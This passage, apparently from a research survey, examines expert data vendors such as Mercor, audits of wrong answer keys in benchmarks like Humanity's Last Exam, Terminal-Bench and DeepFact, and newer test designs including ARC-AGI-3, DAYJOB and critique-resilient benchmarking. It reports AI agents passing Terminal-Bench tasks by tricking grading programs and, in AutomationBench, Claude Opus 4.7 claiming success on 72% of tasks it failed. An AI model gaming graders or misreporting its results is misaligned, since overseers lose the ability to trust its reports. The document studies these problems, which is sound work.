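The behaviour of Mercor's customers is better evidence that they need experts. In March 2026 hackers took an estimated four terabytes of the company's data, including records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its training systems. Meta stopped working with Mercor and had not resumed by July. Foody nevertheless told Lazarus that every leading AI developer had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach, and revenue doubled in about four months. Lazarus suggested that the developers might have no other source of expert work on this scale.

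Useful items also seem to take more work than before. In 2019, a crowdworker could fool a model with one sentence in a few minutes, whereas an item for a simulated company may take one team days of work before a second team starts looking for the model's weaknesses. The cost per item could therefore rise even if hourly pay falls. By the earlier arithmetic, when a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, writers need four times as many drafts for each sound item that the model fails, so hourly pay would have to fall by three quarters to keep the cost per item the same.

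A growing market could account for much of the increase without either explanation. New AI developers have started buying, and Mercor now sells to banks and other large companies. Revenue depends on the price and the number of items, but the published accounts give only total revenue. To separate the two, someone would have to measure the cost of a confirmed failure in one field against several generations of models, as Nie and colleagues did with crowdworkers.

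Mercor's forecasts fit poorly with the idea that experts are gaining bargaining power. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Contractors' pay is its largest expense, so their share of each dollar of revenue would have to fall. Mercor plans to get part of the increase by selling to other kinds of customers and by selling simulated software, which it can reuse. It plans to earn more from each hour of expert work rather than pass most of the gains on to the experts.

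The pay figures suggest a divided market. A few specialists can charge several hundred dollars an hour, while many educated generalists compete for irregular work on worsening terms. The cost of a useful item has probably risen in fields where models are already strong, but the vendors' revenues do not prove this.

### Annotators who use models to do the work

All the vendors forbid annotators to use AI on their tasks, because customers pay for human expertise they can trust as a standard. Mercor's contractors install monitoring software that records what they do on their computers and prompts them to confirm they are still working if they stop typing for several minutes. In the 凤凰网 feature, employees at data companies say that keeping out machine-written material is a constant battle.

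The vendors' time limits make cheating more attractive. The retail specialist who wrote dashboard tasks was given eight hours per task, then five, then three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, gave her task to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked how to change it so that they could not answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result looked machine-written and, if so, had it make the text sound more human. This is a single example of how a worker can get past the checks, and it does not show how common the practice is.

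Help from a model does not necessarily make a question worse. The crowdworkers in *Models in the Loop* worked faster with an approved assistant but still judged each question themselves. The danger is greater when an annotator also takes the answer key or rubric from a chatbot and cannot tell whether it is right.

If a chatbot supplied an item's answer key and the key is wrong, testing the item on the customer's model does not catch the error, because the model's disagreement with the key is counted as the model's failure. The customer would then pay an expert's rate for another model's mistake.

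## 2025 to 2026: audits of expert answers and expert checking

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how often answer keys are wrong in tests written by experts. Others measured how well and how quickly experts find mistakes in material from their own fields.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam paid readers to report errors until March 2025. Phan and colleagues removed the errors that readers had correctly reported, along with questions that were too easy to look up. To find those questions, they picked out ones that a model could answer only with a web search, and a person checked each one. The public set shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500.

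Later that year FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed remaining errors while testing its agent on the biology and chemistry questions. It audited those questions with human reviewers and AI. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading when compared with published research. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

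The organisers revised their paper in response. They reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and reported an error rate of about 18%, compared with an estimated 15.4% for the whole public set.

Differences in method may explain part of the gap between 29% and 18%. FutureHouse compared answers with the literature and counted misleading ones, whereas the organisers counted how often experts disagreed with the answer key. Both methods can err, because an answer may be right even though nobody has published it, and two experts can share a misconception. A perfect model would score about 82% in these fields if the organisers' figure is right, and 71% if FutureHouse's is.

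Phan and colleagues call this limit the noise ceiling. They have spent a year correcting a separate version of the test, HLE-Rolling, with internal checks and advice from outside experts, so that researchers can switch to it when models reach the ceiling. The version released in September 2026 also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Corrected answer keys should raise the scores of good models and harder questions should lower them, so the difference between a model's scores on the old and new versions does not measure the effect of the corrections.

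The organisers have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the original test, which may be only about ten points below the highest score that the faulty answer keys allow. If the refinement removed most of those keys, nearly all of the 32 points that Opus 5.5 missed on HLE-Diamond are due to its own mistakes, and scores have more room to improve on the smaller test than on the original.

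### How the filter collects wrong keys

The way the organisers selected questions helps explain the many errors. Suppose a chemist writes a question that the models can already solve, but a slip in the last line of the solution leads the chemist to enter the wrong answer as the key. The models answer correctly, the platform marks them all wrong, and the question goes to the reviewers. Without the slip, the platform would have rejected the question as too easy.

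Even a low rate of wrong answer keys can have a large effect. Northcutt and colleagues found an average error rate of about 3% in ordinary test sets. At that rate, 2,100 of the 70,000 attempts that Phan and colleagues logged would have wrong keys. If no model gave the same wrong answer as the key, all 2,100 would pass the filter and make up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. These numbers are rough because contributors could submit several versions of a question, but the finished test may contain as many errors as it does without the specialists having been careless.

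Adding more models to the filter makes the problem worse. The filter removes a question with a correct answer key as soon as any model solves it, but removes a question with a wrong key only if a model makes the same mistake as the author. Guo's image data show the same effect. Reviewers could skip long solutions, which made it harder for them to catch the wrong keys that got through.

Editing a test to lower its scores can introduce the same kind of fault without any filter. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, for which a language model wrote extra wrong options. Scores fell as intended, but some of the new options were so implausible that they added nothing, and others were in fact correct. A second correct option lowers scores just as a plausible wrong one does, because a model that chooses it gets no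 credit.

Balepur and colleagues used language models to look for such flaws in 12 multiple-choice tests, following 19 rules that teachers use for writing exam questions. Removing the questions with writing errors changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random did, so the errors can do more than limit how high models can score. The counts of flaws are rough, though. The best model they tried as a judge agreed with a human annotator on 82% of decisions about writing errors, while a judge that never reported an error would have agreed on 74%.

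### Tasks that every agent failed

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents that work on a computer by typing commands and editing files. Each task comes with a solution by its author and a program that grades the result. A reviewer can run the author's solution to see whether the task is possible. This gives some evidence on whether a task that nobody passes is hard or faulty, a question that *APIFlow-Bench* left open.

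Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, studied the records from building the third version of Terminal-Bench. The records cover 639 tasks and 28,801 runs, with agent costs of about $106,000. On 125 of the tasks, no agent passed in an ordinary run. The records also include runs of the task authors' solutions, runs with an empty submission, and runs in which an agent could pass by any means, including cheating. The researchers checked each task for possible faults in a fixed order and gave it the first label that fitted.

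| What the records showed | Tasks | What the builders should do |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own solution failed | 14 | Repair the task |
| Faults in the computing environment caused at least half of the failures | 8 | Fix the environment and run the task again |
| Agents could pass only by tricking the grading program | 4 | Redesign or remove the task |
| None of these, and the author's solution passed every time | 78 | Keep the task as a "certified-unsolved candidate" |
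| None of these, but too little evidence that the task can be solved | 21 | Leave the question open |

The records therefore show a definite fault in 26 of the 125 tasks, or about a fifth. The other 21 of the 47 uncertified tasks are open cases and may have no fault.

An agent can score zero because it failed the task or because the environment broke. On a task called iron-codex, agents failed all 33 times, although the author's solution worked and the environment was sound. Half of the failed runs produced more than 275,000 tokens of output, so the agents were trying. On another task, pipeline-tied-weights, the environment broke all 18 runs before the agent had done any real work.

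A certificate proves that the grading program accepts at least one solution, so the task is possible. It does not prove that the program would accept a different, equally good solution. It also does not prove that the agents failed at the difficult part, since they may have spent their time trying to install software. For 53 of the 78 certified tasks, the evidence is a single run of the author's solution, so only 25 would remain if the certificate required two runs.

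Missing information in the instructions is especially hard to detect this way, because an author who forgets to mention a requirement still knows about it and will write a solution that meets it. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest, but have not yet run, an experiment in which agents attempt the same task with increasingly generous hints. If a small hint is enough for them to succeed, the original instructions may have left something out.

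The 555 proposals left out of the test show why a low pass rate is poor evidence of a task's quality. Agents passed an average of 64% of their runs on tasks that reviewers rejected as too easy, compared with 17% on tasks rejected as ambiguous and 18% on broken or unpredictable ones. A builder who selected tasks only for their low pass rates would have favored the last two groups. The reasons for rejection are approximate, because a language model assigned one to each proposal after a single reading of the reviewers' discussion.

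### Specialists checking research reports

A program can grade a Terminal-Bench task, but much expert work has no such program. AI agents now write long research reports that combine findings from many papers, and a single sentence may take hours to verify. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists can verify claims in these reports.

The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health, control theory and environmental engineering. Each specialist proposed six research questions on topics where they had published as first author. AI agents wrote a report on each question, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers then picked 40 important or risky claims from each report, and the specialists decided whether the scientific literature supported each claim.

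A quarter of the items were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. Most were sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to introduce an error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualification. The rest were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew they had to pass them to receive full pay. Afterwards they saw which items were tests and confirmed that the tests were sound.

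Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. Of these claims, 120 contained a planted error, so the specialists misjudged at least 28% of the planted errors, and as many as 47% if they recognised all the true claims.

The headline figure probably understates the specialists' accuracy on ordinary work, because most of the hidden claims were false. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set turned out to be unsupported. If the specialists recognised every true claim and caught real errors as often as planted ones, they would have judged about 87% of these other claims correctly. They would still have caught only slightly more than half of the errors, which are what a checker is supposed to find.

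Huang and colleagues then had the specialists audit their own answers. An AI agent checked each claim separately. When it disagreed with the current answer, it submitted evidence for its own answer, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. The audit ran for three rounds, each with a better agent.

| | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
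| Specialists alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

All three audits together took about half as much time as the first check. By the second audit, the specialists spent less than a third as long on each claim as they had originally, partly because they already knew the reports. The whole project covered 944 claims and took more than 400 hours of expert work. The specialists could have saved some of this time with little loss of accuracy. When the researchers simulated auditing only three quarters of the disagreements, the final accuracy was 89.5%.

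The first audit shows most clearly what the specialists contributed. The agent by itself was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, so the specialist and the agent together did better than either alone. The specialists corrected their answers on 32 of the 40 claims that they had gotten wrong and the agent got right. They also kept their answers on 19 of the 23 claims that they had gotten right and the agent got wrong, so they were not simply deferring to the agent.

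The expert and the model were both wrong on 16 of the hidden claims, and the first audit corrected none of them. Starting from disagreements gives auditors no reason to reopen a claim on which the expert and the model agree. A stronger agent may notice the mistake later, which is one reason accuracy kept rising. The agents themselves also contributed much to the rise. The last one used GPT-5, and when agents audited one another in a separate experiment, the auditing agent also did better than the one it audited.

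The same method suggests that many apparent model errors on older datasets are errors in the data. The *DeepFact* agent initially scored 84.6% on SciFact, which contains scientific claims, and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from chatbot answers. After reviewing the disagreements, the researchers raised their estimates of its accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. More than 60% of the agent's apparent mistakes were therefore probably due to wrong labels, ambiguous claims or similar problems.

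### The labour of checking a proof

Proofs can be checked more reliably than research reports because each step must follow from what came before, but checking them is still slow. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) paid people to grade proofs by three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The 80 problems came from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. The collection has 200 solutions, divided into 1,860 steps.

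The data vendor Turing supplied the annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics. They had the official solution to every problem. After the first grading, each solution went through three rounds of human review, and the researchers made spot checks. The work took more than 500 hours, which is two and a half hours per solution or 16 minutes per step. At $85 an hour, the average rate that Sacra gives for Mercor, grading one solution would cost over $200.

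The annotators spent their time finding gaps that are easy to miss. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one value. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. The annotators marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or depended on an earlier error. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only four of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 were entirely correct.

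These figures underestimate the work of checking new mathematics, because the annotators had official solutions. An annotator who knows one solution to a problem has a good idea of where the difficulty lies, even if the model took another route. When a model proves something for the first time, there is no existing solution to consult. Competition proofs are also shorter than research papers.

Pandit and colleagues also asked 29 models to grade the same steps. They averaged each model's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a model that approved everything would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, but many smaller models scored little better than 50% because they marked almost every step as correct. The specialists in *DeepFact* also seem to have approved too much, since most of their mistakes on the hidden claims must have come from accepting errors.

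GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each graded their own solutions. On most problems, they graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Checking was therefore easier than solving, at least on these problems, so a checker may not need to be as capable as the model that wrote the proof.

### Choosing between research proposals

In the *DeepFact* experiment, the models were already better than unaided specialists and could help them improve. Baig, Joren and Benton found the opposite in *TASTE* (August 2026), which tests how well models judge ideas for AI safety research. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals and compared their choices with experts' choices. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

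A model that guessed on every pair would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is weak evidence of any ability. Newer models did not improve on that result in a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November 2026 in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

The 77% measures agreement, not correctness. If people would disagree with the experts on nearly one pair in four, some of those pairs may have no clearly better proposal, or the experts may have chosen badly. A specialist who disputes a claim in a research report can look up the paper it cites. An expert has less to check in a model's argument for a proposal, because there is usually no paper showing whether the project will turn out well. Developers still seem to need people for this kind of judgment, but they have no independent way to tell how good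 those people are.

### Which kinds of checking fail first

These studies used different tasks and experts, so they do not rank every kind of checking. They do suggest that the first kind to fail is a single reading by one expert who has to notice a mistake that could be anywhere. Knowing the field does not prevent this, since the *DeepFact* specialists were checking reports on their own research topics. Short reviews of specialised questions have the same weakness, and reviewers have far more wrong answer keys to find when the questions have passed through a filter that selects for them.

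Step-by-step checking remains usable for longer, but it becomes expensive while it is still possible. An organisation can pay four people to read each of 200 competition proofs. It would struggle to do the same for everything a model writes during training, which may include many attempts at each of thousands of problems.

The most durable checks require less expert judgment. Running a task author's solution requires none, but it establishes only that the task can be done. Deciding whether an expert's answer or a model's has better evidence takes some expertise, but the reviewer can start where the two disagree. This comparison will not reveal mistakes that the expert and the model share, which may become more common if developers train models on experts' answers.

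## 2026: what people can still write that models fail

By 2026, short, difficult academic questions had become a poor source of model failures. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which collects expert questions with answers such as numbers and polynomials, was by June accepting questions that up to three of five models had solved, a much looser filter than Humanity's Last Exam used. Several groups instead looked for questions that are easy for people but that the best models still get wrong, while others wrote assignments that take a professional hours or days. Anyone can check the answers to the easy questions, so their answer keys are seldom in doubt.

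### Questions that are easy for people

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google wrote 544 questions that test basic skills. The team began with popular social media posts that showed models making elementary mistakes, sorted the mistakes into 23 skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

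A question qualified if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a strong model to fail. The team found 321 questions that met these conditions. The finished test has 136 groups of four questions, each made up of an original and three close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a group. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led on this stricter measure with 92.4%. Random errors would account for much of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

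Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models tested. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

The test shows how quickly models can overcome failures that were easy to find. The team chose its questions in May and June because models failed them, but by November the best models missed only about one in 30. The filter was also loose, since a single mistake by the weakest of the five models could qualify a question. Google is now offering outsiders $50,000 in prizes in a three-week contest for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

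*HumanSightBench* (2026) takes a safer approach to writing easy questions. It first establishes that ordinary people can reliably answer a question, regardless of how models do, and only then tests models on it. This avoids selecting questions because models fail them, which also picks up questions with wrong answer keys. The models tested still showed consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 picture questions, which range from reading text to tracking objects.

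### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games with no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply this over several increasingly difficult levels.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which also runs competitions on its tests, set up a game studio to make them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the process:

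1. A developer describes an idea, and colleagues review it before anyone builds it.
2. The developer builds a prototype and team members play it. Programs also press keys at random for up to a million moves, to find bugs and levels that luck can beat.
3. Ten members of the public try the game. If fewer than two of them finish every level, the developer revises it.

The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. Players need only basic ideas, for example that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. Each game must also differ from the others. The studio checked whether one program could solve two games while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. Thinking of new ideas was often harder than building the games.

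The writers therefore needed original ideas and ordinary people to test them on, rather than better reasoning or more knowledge than a model. But a task could count as easy even if eight of the ten testers failed it.

The scoring rewards efficiency. If a typical successful person needs 10 moves for a level and a model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. Even a model that finished every level would score only 4% if it took five times as many moves as people. Scores were close to zero at first but rose quickly.

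| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July score from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the December scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

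In the standard setup, a model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. The memory features also preserve its hidden reasoning and condense long histories. They raised GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points, which suggests that most of its failures in the standard setup came from losing track of earlier work rather than from failing to understand the games.

The ARC Prize foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models learned to win. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will require models to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

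### Long professional assignments

Mercor and Surge AI, two of the largest expert data vendors, also publish tests of professional work. Both companies have an interest in low model scores, because they profit when AI developers believe models still have much to learn from experts. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives results as of late September 2026, and Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) as of late October.

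| Test | Work | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Tasks of several hours in banking, law and consulting | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| APEX-Accounting | Long accounting tasks | 61.8% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| APEX-SWE | Software engineering | 67.6% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| APEX-1 | Single written answers in banking, law, consulting and medicine | 75.6% | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Tax returns, reviews and advice | 10.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

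Mercor builds the APEX tasks with its own experts and outside companies. In APEX-Agents, models use real office software from Google. In the accounting test, they work across accounting programs, spreadsheets and PDF files.

Tax experts base the assignments in DAYJOB: Tax on situations from their own work. They create the client's records, decide what a good result would contain, and write the grading criteria. Other experts then review each assignment in three stages to check that it is correct, complete and solvable. The test has 50 assignments with a median of 30 files each, including tax returns, payroll records, emails and a photograph of a handwritten receipt.

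In one assignment, a client, Anna, asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. She can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. Either date would qualify, but she moved out in August 2024, so she would lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past August 2027. GPT-6 Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of its five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it every time.

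The DAYJOB scores look much worse than the APEX scores partly because a DAYJOB attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. A model can therefore do most of the work correctly and still have a very low pass rate. Suppose a rubric has 40 criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet at least the 38 needed to pass in only 22% of attempts.

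The leading models' scores also differ very little. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of its attempts and Opus 5.5 passed 9.2%. If each model tried every assignment five times, that is 24 and 23 passes out of 250, compared with 27 for Sonnet 5.5.

Mercor has also paid experts to add new tasks to older tests. BrowseComp asks models to find obscure information online, and CharXiv asks about charts in scientific papers. Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% on the original BrowseComp and 60.5% on the extended version. On CharXiv, its score fell from 96.4% to 84.7%. This is fairly direct evidence that paid experts can still write short questions that leading models fail. But the difference would be exaggerated if models saw some of the original questions in training or if the new answer keys contain mistakes.

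### Why length and realism make tasks hard

To write a short academic question that a model fails, a person has to find something the model cannot do. But a model can fail a long assignment even if it usually gets each step right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, if its errors are independent and it never corrects them.

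The writer also controls the records and so knows what is hidden in them. In one DAYJOB assignment, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log shows its crews working in five states, which may affect where it owes tax. An expert who has seen this happen can write the assignment even if the model knows more tax law. The contractors who inserted bugs for CriticGPT similarly knew what they had hidden.

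*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests models on office tasks that involve several applications. In one task, two meetings clash, and the model has to find the company's policy in a spreadsheet, reschedule the less important meeting and post a summary. In April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. When given hints about which functions to use, but not which values to enter, even small models completed roughly 80% to 100%. Much of the difficulty was therefore finding the right tools and information among many distractions. Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failures.

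Shepard and Salimans, who work at the automation company Zapier, had models write these tasks from patterns in customers' real work. The useful human contribution was a record of what people struggle with, and experts didn't have to write each question.

Length, however, makes tasks hard for models only temporarily. If a model's error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. Long tasks are also not always harder. The best models' APEX scores are about the same on the tasks that take several hours as on the single written answers.

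Length can also produce bad tasks. In *Good Benchmarks* (2026), Bercovich, a contributor to Terminal-Bench, complains that some task writers join many small, easy tasks together. Others often start with instructions that work and delete words until models fail. Like Lue Chee Lip and colleagues, Bercovich suggests adding the missing detail to see whether the task becomes easy.

Bercovich's standard is that two experts who read the instructions should be able to write grading programs that accept the same answers. Surge AI deliberately leaves its instructions incomplete, because an adviser's job includes noticing what a client hasn't asked about. That makes the assignments more realistic, but grading then depends on what experts think a good adviser would mention. Some advisers might argue that a deadline seven months after the later of Anna's two dates was outside her question. Under a 95%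 rule, one or two such disagreements can decide whether a model passes.

### The cost of writing, grading and baselines

Bercovich reports that some Terminal-Bench tasks took months of discussion and well over 40 hours of work by an author and a reviewer. At Mercor's average rate of $85 an hour, 40 hours would cost $3,400, compared with an average prize of $200 for a question in Humanity's Last Exam.

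Writing such a task also takes more than knowledge of the field. The author has to anticipate the different ways a model might reach a correct result and the ways it might cheat the grading program. Bercovich found that domain experts are good at spotting problems in a task but can rarely certify that it is correct. He wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves and have written a task before. There are therefore fewer suitable people than experts.

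Long assignments take more work to grade because they can have several good results. People who write Terminal-Bench tasks have to watch models try different approaches and adjust the grading program to accept every valid one. For tax advice, experts have to write criteria for the calculations, the supporting evidence and the issues a client should know about. A reviewer may have to read dozens of files before checking those criteria.

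Test builders also need a human baseline, a measure of how well people do on the same tasks. The baseline for the ARC-AGI-3 games was cheap. The foundation paid testers $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. Testers tried about nine games per session, so having ten people try one game cost between $130 and $180. By comparison, if ten professionals each spent eight hours on one assignment at $85 an hour, the baseline would cost $6,800 for that assignment and $340,000 for 50 assignments.

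A low score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Professionals also overlook things, and perhaps few would meet 95% of the criteria on a colleague's rubric. A model that passes a tenth of its assignments could be far behind professionals or fairly close to them.

### Whether human writers can stay ahead

One view is that people will keep finding tasks that models fail, because people have experience of real work and models have uneven weaknesses. Bercovich points out that people solve problems every week that could become good tasks. When the third version of Terminal-Bench opened for proposals, the organisers rejected the first several, but once someone had written a good one, many more followed. Models also differ in which tasks they fail. On AutomationBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 had almost the same total score, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus completed.

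Much of the economy is also untested. Mercor's benchmark map covers fewer than a quarter of American occupations. It covers 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. It includes many tasks that lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries do. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

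The other occupations may still have tests that these figures don't count. Mercor left out tests that models had already saturated and tests that only ask for answers or advice, and it limited the number of tests per job family. Some of the gaps may therefore be work that models already do well.

The opposing view is that developers fix each weakness within months of someone testing it. The ARC tests support this. The first version, released in 2019, remained difficult until 2024. The second came out in March 2025, and the winning score in its competition rose from 24% that year to 91% in 2026. The third remained difficult for about six months, at least for models with memory features.

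Developers have a fairly general way to close such gaps. A model can create thousands of tasks similar to those in a test, solve them, check its answers with a program and train on the successful attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it notes that Gemini 3 correctly used the ARC tests' number-to-colour code, although the prompt had not explained it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games deliberately different from the public ones, but scores did not stay low for long.

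Narrow fixes don't always carry over to other tasks. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system designed around three of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0% on another. A weakness that spans many kinds of work may therefore last longer than one limited to a single kind of puzzle.

Both views fit the results so far. People can still write tasks that models fail, but each kind of task stays useful for less time, and its replacement may take months to write. This is a bigger problem for tests than for training, because a developer who buys a training task wants the model to learn to solve it.

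Professional judgment may last longest as a source of difficult items, because no program can generate and check thousands of examples of good tax advice. DAYJOB: Tax is too new to show whether this is true. If it is, human writers will keep their advantage mainly in areas where experts struggle to agree on the right answer.

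## 2025 to 2026: models write the questions and weaker judges settle disputes

If people can no longer write enough questions that models fail, developers can ask models to write them, but someone still has to check the answers. Since 2025, researchers have tried to make this easier for weaker judges, either people or less capable models, by asking them to settle specific disputes instead of grading whole answers.

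### The post-comprehension regime

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe a situation in which the usual ways of building tests no longer measure progress among the best models. They call it the post-comprehension regime. At least one of four conditions holds:

1. People cannot reliably write questions that challenge the best models.
2. People cannot verify the answer key, even if a model supplies one.
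3. People cannot judge a whole answer.
4. People cannot tell whether a question is really hard or just ambiguous.

Marro and colleagues expect all four to become more common. For example, a writer who makes a problem longer or more complicated often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty. Calculators, search engines and AI assistants extend what people can check, but people still have to use them correctly and understand the results.

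So far, the conditions hold only in some fields. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could not check many of its answer keys in the time they had, but tax experts can still write assignments that models fail.

### Questions written by models

Until recently, researchers mostly used model-written problems for training rather than testing. *The Token Games* (2026) attributes this to worries that the problems might have wrong answers, lack necessary assumptions or be ambiguous.

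*Ask-E* (2026) lists projects that replace an expert's answer key by taking questions and answers from existing documents, running code to get the answer, accepting the answer that most models give, or using a separate model trained to score answers. *Ask-E* itself uses no answer key and grades a model's questions by how other models perform on them. As with the Terminal-Bench proposals, though, a low pass rate may mean only that a question is broken.

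In *MathDuels* (2026), models write math problems for one another, so the problems should get harder as better models join. Skill at writing problems turned out to be partly separate from skill at solving them, so the best solver does not necessarily write the hardest problems. The test checks only final answers, not the reasoning behind them.

### Critique-resilient benchmarking

Marro and colleagues also do without a trusted answer key. They accept an answer if no rival model can prove a specific error in it within a fixed budget, a standard they call critique-resilient correctness. The proof of error must include a witness, a short piece of evidence that someone can check without understanding the whole answer, such as a counterexample, a failed test case or a mistake in one line of algebra. Someone who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether one step follows from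 the previous one.

The protocol works as follows:

1. Model A writes a question and answers it.
2. All the other models look for faults in the question and in A's answer. A single upheld complaint eliminates the question.
3. If the question survives, model B answers it. If B fails to answer, A wins.
4. A either accepts B's answer, in which case B wins, or alleges an error and supplies a witness.
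5. A and B can debate the allegation for up to five turns each. The remaining models then vote on it. A unanimous vote is final, and people decide the other cases.

A model can challenge an answer as wrong or too obscure to check, or challenge the question as ill-posed. Allowing challenges for obscurity stops a model from winning with an answer so vague that nobody can refute it. If the judges find a question ill-posed, they discard it and neither side wins.

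One dispute shows how a witness helps. The question asked when the sum of an operator's squared eigenvalues is finite and why this matters. An operator is similar to a matrix but can have infinitely many rows, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. The answering model gave the right condition but called the square root of that sum the "trace norm". The critic replied that this quantity is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and that the trace norm adds up the sizes of the eigenvalues without squaring them.

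If the eigenvalues are 3 and 4, for example, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7. A judge can settle the dispute by looking up two definitions. The answering model admitted its mistake in the debate, and every judge except GPT-3.5 upheld the complaint. GPT-3.5 ruled for the answering model because that model had acknowledged the error, although the instructions said that an admission confirms the complaint. Because of that one dissent, the case went to a person. When a complaint like this succeeds against B's answer, A wins.

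### From disputes to rankings

A statistical model turns the wins and losses into scores:

P(answer survives) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

- β is the strength of the model that answers.
- α is the strength of the model that wrote the question and criticised the answer.
- δ is how much harder this question is than the writer's other questions, and is negative if it is easier.
- σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

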